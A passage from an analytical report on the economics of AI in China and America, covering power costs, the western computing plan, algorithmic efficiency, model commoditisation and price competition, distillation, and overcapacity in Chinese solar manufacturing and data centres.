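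This largely explains why sources disagree about whether Chinese industry pays less for power than American industry. Some quote the subsidised price in western China, or Xie's figure of two cents for desert solar power, which excludes transmission and storage. Others quote what companies pay in coastal cities. Power is cheap in parts of western China, but these figures do not support the claim that it is cheaper in China as a whole than in America. American prices also vary, for example between midday and evening in Texas.

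The difference in electricity bills hardly changes the cost of AI. To match a one-gigawatt Nvidia site, a Chinese company using CloudMatrix systems would need about 2.3 gigawatts. At 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, its power bill would be $1.1 billion a year, some $330 million more than the American site's. The difference is less than 4% of what the American site costs each year. At 10 cents, it would be about $1.2 billion, still far less than the cost of the chips.

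CSIS therefore describes inefficient Chinese chips as a "cost tax" rather than a barrier. That seems right for companies that can get enough chips. But the comparison counts only calculations, not memory or the speed of the links between chips, which also affect how much useful work a system does. Nvidia has since released newer systems, so the gap may have widened. Using less capable chips also means making more of them to do the same work, which takes factory capacity as well as power. The factory capacity matters more to China because its factories can make so few chips.

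### China's western computing plan

China's surplus power is mostly in the west and north, which have the best sites for wind and solar, while its big cities and technology companies are mostly in the east. China has built 46 ultra-high-voltage lines to carry power across the country, according to Xinhua Silk Road, but wind and solar farms in the west still waste electricity when the grid cannot take it.

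In early 2022 the Chinese government launched "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a plan to build data centres near the power and send the data to them. Moving data is cheaper than moving electricity. The plan suits model training, which a company can do thousands of kilometres from its users, better than services that need instant replies.

Damien Ma notes that China's previous energy plan discussed data centres as infrastructure, while the one released in June 2026 treats computing as a source of electricity demand that power planning should account for. The new plan also introduces "green direct connection", which lets a wind or solar farm supply a large customer directly instead of selling all its power through the public grid. Beijing would like to power Chinese data centres with some of the clean-energy equipment that foreign governments complain about China exporting.

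The plan has changed where China builds data centres. The largest clusters are now in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, northern regions with some of the country's highest curtailment, and more are likely in Qinghai and Xinjiang. Alibaba and Tencent have western sites as well as smaller clusters near the eastern cities. A project to supply clean power to the Horinger cluster in Inner Mongolia was operating by June 2026.

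There is much less evidence that data centres are using up the surplus. Chinese power plants ran for an average of 3,119 hours in 2025, 312 fewer than the year before. In the first half of 2026, they averaged 113 fewer hours than in the first half of 2025. In June 2026 the energy regulator was still calling for better connections and forecasting so that the grid could absorb more wind and solar power, according to Global Times' *China's national energy administration calls for stronger measures to boost new-energy consumption* (2026).

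Even if the plan worked perfectly, the data centres that the IEA expects China to add by 2030 would use only about 60% of what one year's new solar and wind farms produce. Data centres also need power at night, when solar farms produce nothing. Running the chips only in daylight could save money on electricity, but leaving them idle would cost far more. Most data centres in western China will therefore also use wind, batteries and coal.

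The plan gives China more places to run chips cheaply, but it cannot supply the chips, and some of the centres built so far are partly idle. The plan would become much more valuable if the chip shortage ended.

### Algorithms as a third input

A better algorithm lets a company train an equally good model with fewer calculations, which saves both chips and electricity. If algorithms improve fast enough, a country short of either could still keep up.

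Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave this idea strong support in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, including some that were the most capable of their time. Outside estimates of the compute behind its models had usually been too high.

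That weakens forecasts that assume each generation of models must use several times as much power as the last. In 2025 Anthropic expected to need a two-gigawatt data centre for a single training run in 2027 and a five-gigawatt one in 2028. But the final training run is a small part of a company's computing. Ostrovsky reports that it made up less than a quarter of research computing costs at the three AI companies Epoch AI examined. Experiments make up much of the rest, and serving customers requires additional computing.

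Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic's spending is consistent with that. If the company could replace chips with ingenuity, it would not need to quadruple its spending every year. According to Epoch AI, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, as Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains. One model that Tadepalli uses, devised by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is:

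software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

China has about a fifth as many advanced computing clusters as America. If research compute follows the same ratio and research labour is equal, the formula puts China's rate of progress at just under half of America's. China would need nearly four times America's research labour to match America's rate. The formula's exponents are rough guesses. AI systems also now do part of the research, which requires still more compute.

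Some algorithms also work better at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model runs for each token. In Davidson's invented numbers, the design barely improves the efficiency of a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. If real algorithms behave this way, a Chinese company with fewer chips will gain less from copying an American method.

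But China can copy algorithms more easily than chip factories. Researchers publish their methods, change jobs and work out what rivals have done. This may be why the best Chinese models are, by Graylin's estimate, only a few months behind the best American ones despite the large gap in compute. Better algorithms make China's chip shortage less damaging, but American companies can use the same improvements on more chips.

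### Signs that the constraint had moved

In America, unused assets show whether power or chips are the limit. Chips in storage mean that power is the limit, while finished buildings with power but no chips mean that chips are. Nadella described the first problem in late 2025, and a year later buyers were still short of chips as well, so neither input was plentiful. Shorter waits for turbines and for grid connections in Northern Virginia would show that power was becoming less of a limit. Musk and Lehane would have been right if companies started buying fewer chips because they had nowhere to plug them in, or moved large projects abroad mainly to find electricity.

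If Chinese companies obtained many more advanced chips, from their own factories or from abroad, the effects should appear first in the electricity data. Data centres would grow faster than the IEA expects, and wind and solar farms in western China would waste less power. Chinese technology companies would probably also close some of the spending gap with their American rivals. The price of electricity and the efficiency of Huawei's systems would start to matter much only once companies could choose between chips instead of taking whatever they could get.

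Algorithms would be harder to judge, because one impressive Chinese model could result from copying or from an unusually large share of the country's chips. The evidence would be more convincing if a Chinese company matched the best American models for several generations in a row while using a fraction of their total compute, including compute for experiments.

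## Whether AI will become a cheap commodity as solar panels did

Solar panels became a commodity years ago, and buyers now choose them mainly on price. AI is only partly a commodity. Many companies cheaply sell models with last year's abilities, but the strongest models are still expensive, and the chips that run them are not a commodity at all.

### What made solar panels a commodity

Solar panels are a standard product. Manufacturers test them under the same light and temperature and label each one with its output in watts, so a developer can compare suppliers by price per watt. Efficiency and durability matter too, but they justify only modest differences in price. A solar farm produces the same electricity whoever made its panels, and its developer can buy the next batch from another manufacturer.

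New companies could also buy the machinery. By the mid-2000s German, Swiss and American equipment makers were selling complete production lines, and Chinese toolmakers later sold cheaper ones.

The basic design of solar panels changed slowly. Most still use crystalline silicon, as the first practical cell did. Australian researchers developed an improved cell known as PERC in the 1980s, but it did not reach mass production until the 2010s. Companies that entered the industry late therefore had years to master one design before the next replaced it.

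### Chips, models and services

AI chips, the models that run on them and the services that companies build from the models meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Condition | AI chips | AI models | AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard product | No. Software for one maker's chips needs work before it runs well on another's | Partly. Many accept requests in the same format, but their abilities differ | No. They differ in features, security and links to customers' systems |
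| Buyers compare a single price | Partly. Price per calculation ignores memory and the links between chips | Partly. Most sellers charge per token, but some models use far more tokens per task | Rarely. Contracts bundle many things together |
| Anyone can buy the machinery | No. Few factories can make advanced chips, and China cannot buy the best machines | Partly. Anyone can download open-weight models, but training new ones takes scarce chips | Yes. A company can rent or download a model and build on it |
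| Basic design changes slowly | No. New generations arrive about once a year | No. Rivals match or overtake the best model within months | No, although customers' habits change slowly |

Chips are the part of AI least like solar panels. Chinese solar companies could buy the machines that made the best cells of their day, but Chinese chipmakers can't buy the machines that make the best chips. Chips might become more interchangeable if large buyers moved more of their work to other designs, but for chips to become cheap, demand would also have to stop exceeding supply.

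AI models are closer to being a commodity. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) describes testing a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI on the day it appeared. The test used a command that works with any service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so switching suppliers meant changing little more than a web address and a model name.

But price per token is a worse measure than price per watt, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs four times as much, at $8 and $40. On a standard set of tests, though, Fable cost about 13 times as much per task, $26.54 compared with $2.11, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, two pages from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models. One reason is that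 Fable wrote 275 million tokens during the tests and Kimi 150 million. The comparison is approximate, because the two results may come from different versions of the tests.

Running open-weight models for other people is the part of AI most like selling solar panels. Any company with enough chips can offer the same model, so hosts compete on price and speed. The business is already large. Fireworks, one such host, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). That is twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March.

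Services for office workers and consumers are harder to replace, and cheap models can help the companies that sell them. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Jason Ma, 2026) reports that Microsoft was considering offering a DeepSeek model in Copilot Cowork, its AI agent for office work. Microsoft would keep its customers and change only the model supplier.

### Signs that models are becoming interchangeable

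Use of Chinese models grew quickly as the price war cut their prices by more than 90%. Leia Wang reports that use of AI models on China's public clouds reached 536.7 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025, nearly five times the total for all of 2024, or nearly ten times as many tokens per month. If prices had fallen by 90% over the same period, revenue would hardly have grown. The price cuts and the growth in use did not coincide exactly, but weak revenue would fit Lee's account. *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that price competition has made it hard for Chinese companies to earn money from their models and that few people pay for the leading Chinese chatbots.

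The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen even faster. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from Stanford University's AI Index. By that estimate, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, halving about every three months. Solar panels took 15 years to become 91% cheaper, roughly an 11-fold drop.

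However, few customers still want a model as weak as GPT-3.5, and the price of the best models has fallen much less. In March 2023, OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4. Fable 5.2's output costs only a third less per token, and current models often write many more tokens before they answer.

American companies are cutting prices too. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic cut the prices of its top models, which had been $10 and $50, by 20% in November 2026. The new prices were 20% lower than those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, describes an industry price war. China has more sellers, which usually makes price competition harsher. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts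 three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones.

Chinese models have also won many users. In February 2026 they processed more tokens than American models for the first time on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. In March, Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models, with about 41% of downloads.

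Both figures exaggerate China's share of the market. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare models and prices, and its data leave out ChatGPT, Anthropic's own apps and most large companies' direct contracts. It also measures tokens rather than revenue, and at the prices above, Kimi would have to process four times as many tokens as Fable to earn the same amount. Hugging Face leaves out the strongest American models because their owners do not let anyone download them, and its download counts do not show how many people went on to use a model.

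Jin and colleagues also found that American and Chinese researchers mention Chinese open models in scientific papers at similar rates, and that developers in both countries took up new ones at similar speeds, although growth levelled off sooner in America. But American patents hardly ever mention Chinese models, while they often mention ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's Llama. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies avoid disclosing their use of Chinese models for legal and political reasons. Patents would also be slow to reflect the models' recent popularity, because patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing.

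### How far behind Chinese models are

Recent estimates of the gap between the best Chinese and American models range from about two months to eight.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) gives one of the smallest estimates of the lag. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

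Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

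The estimates differ partly because they cover different models, dates and tests. A delay in months does not show how much worse a model is. Epoch AI's average delay of four months corresponds to eight points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Gaining eight points would take almost seven months at the average rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024. The four-month and seven-month figures can both be right because the top scores rise in jumps.

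Percentage gaps are even less informative. Lee cites Stanford's finding that the gap between the leading models had narrowed to 2.7% by March 2026. That difference in scores could be trivial or very large, depending on how hard the last few points are to gain.

Broad indexes can also hide weaknesses. In July 2026 Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, finished ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a ranking of written answers while costing 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reported tests of the model's ability to attack computer systems. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20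 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5.

The American models were tested with their safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models could do, not what they would do for ordinary customers. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's performance is similarly uneven outside security. It nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of command-line work, scoring 65.7% against 66.4%, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch. On a test of rebuilding whole programs, it scored 31.5, compared with 65.0 for a commercial rival.

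### Whether buyers still pay for the best model

AI models were not yet a commodity in October 2026, since models with similar scores differed substantially in price. The scores below come from Willison. The price for GPT-6 Astra follows from Forlini's statement that Fable 5.2 costs 20% less, and the price for Opus 5.5 follows from Willison's statement that Opus costs twice as much as Kimi.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Score, October 2026 |
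|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 / $10 | 55 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 53 |

Kimi scored higher on this index than two American models that cost five times as much. Either buyers were slow to react, or the more expensive models were better in ways the index did not measure. The harder tests suggest the second explanation.

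Kimi's apparent parity was also brief. Fable 5.2 came out 17 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro and scored 65. By early December Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). On Epoch AI's separate index, Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on its release, five points above the previous high, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within about a week.

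The frontier is further ahead than these comparisons show, because they include only publicly available models. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios (November 2026) reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but nothing suggests that theirs are as strong.

Anthropic's revenue is better evidence that customers pay for quality. It rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to an analysis of the company's prospectus (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute, but by the second quarter of 2026 it earned more than two dollars. Revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, 45% more than in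 the second (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

That was slower growth than before, and Mowshowitz blames it mainly on customers' disappointment with several Claude models at a time when GPT-6 Astra was impressive. So customers do switch between suppliers, but in this case they seem to have wanted a better model rather than a cheaper one.

AI could still become a commodity despite high revenue today. Polysilicon makers earned very large profits during a shortage in 2008, until new plants opened and the price collapsed. AI companies are also selling during a shortage, in their case of compute. Anthropic's overall margin is also much thinner than its income per dollar of compute would lead one to expect. Its adjusted operating profit, which leaves out costs such as paying employees in shares, was 10% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

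Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding sceptic of the AI boom, expects AI companies' margins to stay thin. Jason Ma reports that Marcus compares these companies with airlines, which have high costs, strong competition and expensive equipment made by others. Marcus argues that the AI companies are all building "more or less the same product". That is a fair description for most people's uses of AI, but not for the hardest work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, similarly concludes that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than its cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but is worth having for long, complex or difficult tasks.

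### How followers catch up

Cloutier and colleagues think the gap between open and closed models widens and narrows in cycles. A leading company finds a new way to improve models and pulls ahead, then others reproduce the method and catch up until the next advance. They divide the history of language models into three eras. The first began with scaling up early models, the second with teaching models to reason, and the third with training them to carry out tasks on their own. In each era after the first, open models took about half as long as in the previous era to match the closed model that started it.

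This does not mean that the gap itself halves each time, because the leader keeps improving while others chase its earlier model. In *The State of Chinese AI*, Gwern (2024) predicted that Chinese companies would catch up with any given achievement but find that the leading edge had moved on. Two years later, that is still true of the frontier. Gwern was less accurate about demand, expecting cheap open models to be good for only some things and to excite few customers. Cloutier and colleagues say Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, can do many of the coding and office tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

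Distillation is one way to catch up quickly. A developer collects a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions or tasks, discards the poor ones, and trains its own model to produce similar output. This can save much of the expensive trial and error that went into the stronger model, but the copy learns little about subjects that the questions did not cover or that the original refused to discuss. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at cyberattacks than at other work.

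In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, September 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quoted an unnamed American official who called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

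It is hard to tell who is right. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Distillation could explain why Kimi needed so much less computing, but so could better algorithms, which Kaplan credits with most of the recent progress in America too.

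Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as America restricts both distillation and chips. The American official's explanation would look stronger if the gap grew soon after American companies blocked distillation, while Chinese companies still had as many chips as before.

Solar know-how spread more openly than AI know-how has. Equipment makers built their knowledge into the production lines they sold, and Chinese engineers who had studied abroad brought more know-how home. Shi Zhengrong, for example, trained at the University of New South Wales in Australia, a leading centre of solar research, before founding Suntech in 2001.

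The equipment makers wanted to sell their best machines to as many customers as possible. AI companies earn something from a customer who distils their models, but they lose more if that customer becomes a cheaper rival. To prevent this, they can close suspicious accounts, hide their models' reasoning or keep their best models to themselves. Chinese developers can't distil a model they can't use, so the gap between American and Chinese models could widen if American companies released fewer of their best models. According to Axios, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are already debating whether to keep future models for internal use, although their reason is safety.

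### Whether a lead compounds

Unlike a solar panel, an AI model can help people build its successor by writing code and running experiments, so a company with a better model might improve faster and pull further ahead.

Suppose that a follower makes the same progress as the leader after a fixed delay. The gap between them is then roughly:

capability gap = delay × rate of progress

At a rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a follower four months behind the leader trails by about 4.7 points. If AI doubled the rate of progress, the same four-month delay would leave it 9.3 points behind.

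The delay itself would grow only if the leader had something, such as more chips, that the follower still lacked when it reached the same stage. America has more chips now, and that advantage matters more if AI does the research, because AI researchers run on chips. Distillation and published methods tend to shorten the delay by letting the follower skip steps.

The evidence that AI is already speeding up progress is mixed. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own work, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment.

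A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). Both his statement and the October report can be true, because research may be getting harder and AI could be doing a great deal just to keep progress at its old rate. Progress may also have sped up since the report. But the report relied on measurements and Kavukcuoglu gave none, so it deserves more weight for now.

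Epoch AI's index also rose in a straight line from September 2024 until at least mid-2026, whereas a compounding lead should eventually make it curve upwards. Fable 5.2's score in November was above that line, but one or two strong models are not enough to show that the trend has changed. A point near the top of the index also may not represent the same amount of progress as a point near the bottom.

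Anthropic is betting heavily that AI will speed up its research. According to Mowshowitz, the company makes this bet the core of its business plan in its prospectus and says it will lose to its rivals if the bet fails. This is Anthropic's expectation and doesn't show whether AI has sped up its research so far.

### What a plateau or rapid progress would favour

If models stopped improving, followers could probably match the best public ones within a year. Customers would then have little reason to pay extra, and whoever could supply adequate AI most cheaply and in the largest quantities would have the advantage. Chatham House had this outcome in mind when it compared Chinese AI with solar panels. It would suit China's many developers of open-weight models, if they or their customers could get enough chips. American cloud companies could also do well by running the same Chinese models on their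 much larger stock of chips.

Rapid progress favours America as long as its companies stay ahead. If progress continues at its recent pace, each generation of models will become cheap within months, but by then the leader will be selling a better one. That would resemble the market in 2026, when Chinese companies led in downloads but American ones earned most of the money. If AI also begins to speed up research, a lead of a few months will become more valuable, as will the extra chips needed to keep it.

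AI could also keep improving beyond what most customers need. A business that uses it to summarise documents may be satisfied with a cheap model for years, however good the best models become. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's bet on frontier models may be losing ground to cheaper open ones. Anthropic's growth, however, suggests that many customers still want more than the cheap models offer. If that demand stopped growing, the effect on prices would be much the same as if the technology had stopped improving.

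## Who pays if too much is built, and what is left

When an industry builds too much, buyers benefit and others take the losses. In Chinese solar, the losses have fallen on manufacturers' shareholders, state banks and local governments. In American AI, the shareholders of a few very profitable companies would lose first, but lenders and landlords carry a growing share of the risk.

### Where the money comes from

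Chinese solar manufacturers raised money from state banks, local governments and the stock market. China's AI build-out relies on the same sources, as well as government guidance funds and the profits of the big technology companies.

The guidance funds' 7.7 trillion yuan of commitments overstates the money available for AI. Leia Wang explains that the figure covers 2,178 funds in many industries and counts capital that investors have promised but may not have paid in. Excluding funds that build ordinary infrastructure with private partners lowers the total to 6.4 trillion yuan. The funds aimed at chips and AI are much smaller. The national chip fund raised almost 690 billion yuan in three rounds between 2014 and 2024, and a national AI fund that began in January 2025 has 60 billion yuan.

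Local governments pay for many computing centres through financing vehicles, companies they own that borrow on their behalf. These companies already have heavy debts, according to the technology commentator 赛格大道 (2026) in *全国500座智算中心*. Beijing is also drafting a plan to fund a national network of computing hubs, according to The Business Times' *China prepares two trillion yuan plan to fund nationwide AI build-out* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*, reports that the plan would spend $295 billion over five years and that 80% of the technology would be Chinese. That is about $59 billion a year, 8% of what the four big American companies plan to spend in 2026.

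China's private companies are stretching their finances too. In the second quarter of 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all had negative free cash flow: their capital spending exceeded the cash their businesses brought in. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that this was the first time on record that all three had done so at once. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity and rents nearly all of that share, so its landlords carry some of the risk.

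American technology companies used to pay for data centres mostly out of profits, but their spending has outgrown those profits. Storm reports in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* that large technology companies sold $75 billion of bonds to pay for AI in September and October 2025 alone, after selling an average of $32 billion of bonds a year over the previous decade. Storm also cites a JPMorgan Chase projection that cash flow and high-quality bonds could cover the roughly $700 billion needed for data centres in 2026, but not the $1.4 trillion needed in 2030.

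Leases and private credit (lending by investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market) fill part of the gap. In 2025, for example, Meta sold 80% of its Louisiana data-centre project to funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl and will rent the buildings back.

The American government helps less directly than the Chinese one. Federal tax law lets companies deduct the whole cost of new servers in the first year, which postpones their tax bills, and in 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres. Both measures make building cheaper or quicker for a company that has already decided to build, whereas in China a local government often makes that decision itself. OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal loan guarantee in 2025, but the company backed away from the idea after a public outcry.

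### Why investors follow the crowd

Chinese officials have good reason to build what other officials are building. 赛格大道 cites a count of Chinese cities' latest five-year plans, in which 119 cities mentioned AI and 113 mentioned chips. China has 293 prefecture-level cities, so about two in five mentioned AI.

Beijing has asked for self-sufficiency in computing, which is hard for a mayor to demonstrate. A data centre is easier, because officials can report its cost, count its racks and hold an opening ceremony. Companies that rent computing power care about different numbers, such as the cost of producing a million tokens, so a mayor can meet every target with a centre that hardly anyone uses.

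Private investors in China are also in a hurry. Leia Wang found that more than 80% of Chinese venture deals require a start-up to buy back the investor's shares, with interest, if it misses a target such as going public by a set date. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. Investors with these terms prefer industries the government has endorsed, because other investors are likely to put money into them soon.

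American executives face a different pressure. Google could lose its main business if it spends too little and AI turns out to be hugely valuable, whereas if it spends too much, its rivals will probably have made the same mistake. Storm calls this a herd mentality based on fear of missing out. Investors have encouraged it, and according to the Caixin Global commentary, they no longer demand any extra return for the risk of holding American shares.

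The companies also depend on one another financially. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, which plans to buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also owns part of CoreWeave, which rents out AI servers and whose largest customer is Microsoft, another investor in OpenAI. Suppliers in many industries finance their customers, and the practice is not improper. But these deals make demand look more independent than it is, and trouble at OpenAI would hurt Nvidia both as a supplier and as a shareholder.

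### How solar factories outran demand

Michael Pettis (2025), in *What's New about Involution?*, traces the worst of the solar glut to the collapse of China's property market in 2021 and 2022. Property investment had supported economic growth for decades. When it fell, Beijing steered money into manufacturing to keep total investment growing, whether or not anyone expected enough customers. Solar panels, batteries and electric cars received a large share because the government considered them strategic.

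According to Rhodium Group, China can now make about 1,500 gigawatts of solar cells a year. That is about two and a half times the roughly 600 gigawatts of panels that the industry association SolarPower Europe estimates the world installed in 2024. Companies have another 458 gigawatts of cell capacity under construction and have announced 1,300 more, though they may never build much of it.

Twenty-two listed companies that make solar panels or their main components lost a net 31.4 billion yuan (about $4.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, according to *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿* (魏, 2026), an article for the business news service Yicai. Nineteen of the 22 lost money. LONGi, one of the largest, has made a loss in every quarter since late 2023, and its liabilities rose from 57% to 67% of its assets over that time. Five of the 22 companies have liabilities above 80% of their assets,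 and one has more liabilities than assets.

The rest of the solar industry did much better. The 99 listed solar companies together nearly broke even, with the profitable ones earning 36.1 billion yuan and the others losing 37.1 billion. The glut is in panels and their components. Makers of inverters, which convert a panel's output into the type of current the grid uses, were among the companies that made money.

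Demand then fell as well. China installed 111 gigawatts of solar power in the first nine months of 2026, 54% less than in the same months of 2025, when developers had rushed to build before the change in prices.

### Why companies and provinces did not cut back

All the manufacturers would gain if the industry closed a third of its factories, but a company that closed its own would lose its customers to competitors. It can also make sense to keep a loss-making factory open. Suppose a solar panel costs 100 yuan to make. Materials, power and wages account for 75 yuan, and the other 25 covers loans and other costs that continue even if the factory stops. If panels sell for 80 yuan, the company loses 20 yuan per panel by staying open, but would lose the equivalent of 25 by stopping production.

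That reasoning fails once the price drops below 75 yuan, and Pettis reports that many manufacturers were selling below that kind of cost by late 2024. Local governments helped keep them going. A province that let its factory close would lose jobs and tax revenue, while manufacturers everywhere would benefit from the higher prices.

Beijing has a similar problem on a national scale. Pettis argues that if the government cuts investment in solar, it must raise investment somewhere else or accept slower growth and higher unemployment. CREA estimates that clean energy as a whole drove more than a third of China's growth in 2025, so a deep cut would be hard to offset.

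The government tried to restrain the industry. In 2024 it required companies to pay for at least 30% of a new solar factory with their own capital, and it raised efficiency standards. In July 2025 the Communist Party's leadership made fighting involution an economic priority. Polysilicon producers discussed a 50-billion-yuan fund to buy and close about a third of their industry's capacity, and polysilicon prices rose by nearly 70% that month.

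More than a year later, most of the surplus appeared to remain. Polysilicon plants ran at about 35% of capacity in October 2026, according to *光伏六巨头前三季度亏损250亿元* (陆, 2026). Unsold stocks at the end of that month would have met six and a half months of demand.

Rhodium concludes that the campaign has "fizzled out". The government's new five-year plan treats solar as an industry to maintain and upgrade, and policies for closing factories are disappearing. Investment in solar factories fell by 80% from its peak, to about $16 billion in 2025, but this doesn't remove existing factories, and companies losing so much money would have had to cut back anyway.

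There is some evidence on the other side. Several large manufacturers lost less in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and one, Aiko, made a small profit. *透视光伏行业三季报* (殷, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, three compulsory national standards will limit the energy factories use to make polysilicon and wafers and set minimum efficiencies for panels and inverters. Companies with old equipment may be unable to afford upgrades, and a province would find it harder to protect a factory that breaks a national standard.

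However, the recovery is narrow so far. It is strongest among companies with newer cell designs, while 财新网's *部分光伏龙头三季度减亏 但行业供需失衡仍延续* (2026) reports that polysilicon makers' losses are still growing. Rhodium's conclusion fits the evidence up to late 2026. If polysilicon plants are still running at 35% or 40% of capacity a year after the standards take effect, that conclusion will look right for the longer term too.

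### China's idle data centres

Chinese local governments have already built too many AI data centres of the wrong kind. The usual figures date from 2025. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Chinese investors launched more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024 and that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused. A Reuters investigation in Malay Mail (2025) cited four sources who put utilisation at 20% to 30%. It also found that developers had cancelled more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

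Newer figures give a similar average. A government research institute estimated that China's AI centres supplied 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025 and that customers used 1.4 billion of them, or 36.8%. The estimate probably leaves out much of what the big technology companies run, because about 430,000 chips running all year would supply 3.8 billion hours, and China has far more AI chips than that. China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use in June 2026 and nearly 400 more under construction or planned, according to official data cited by 赛格大道.

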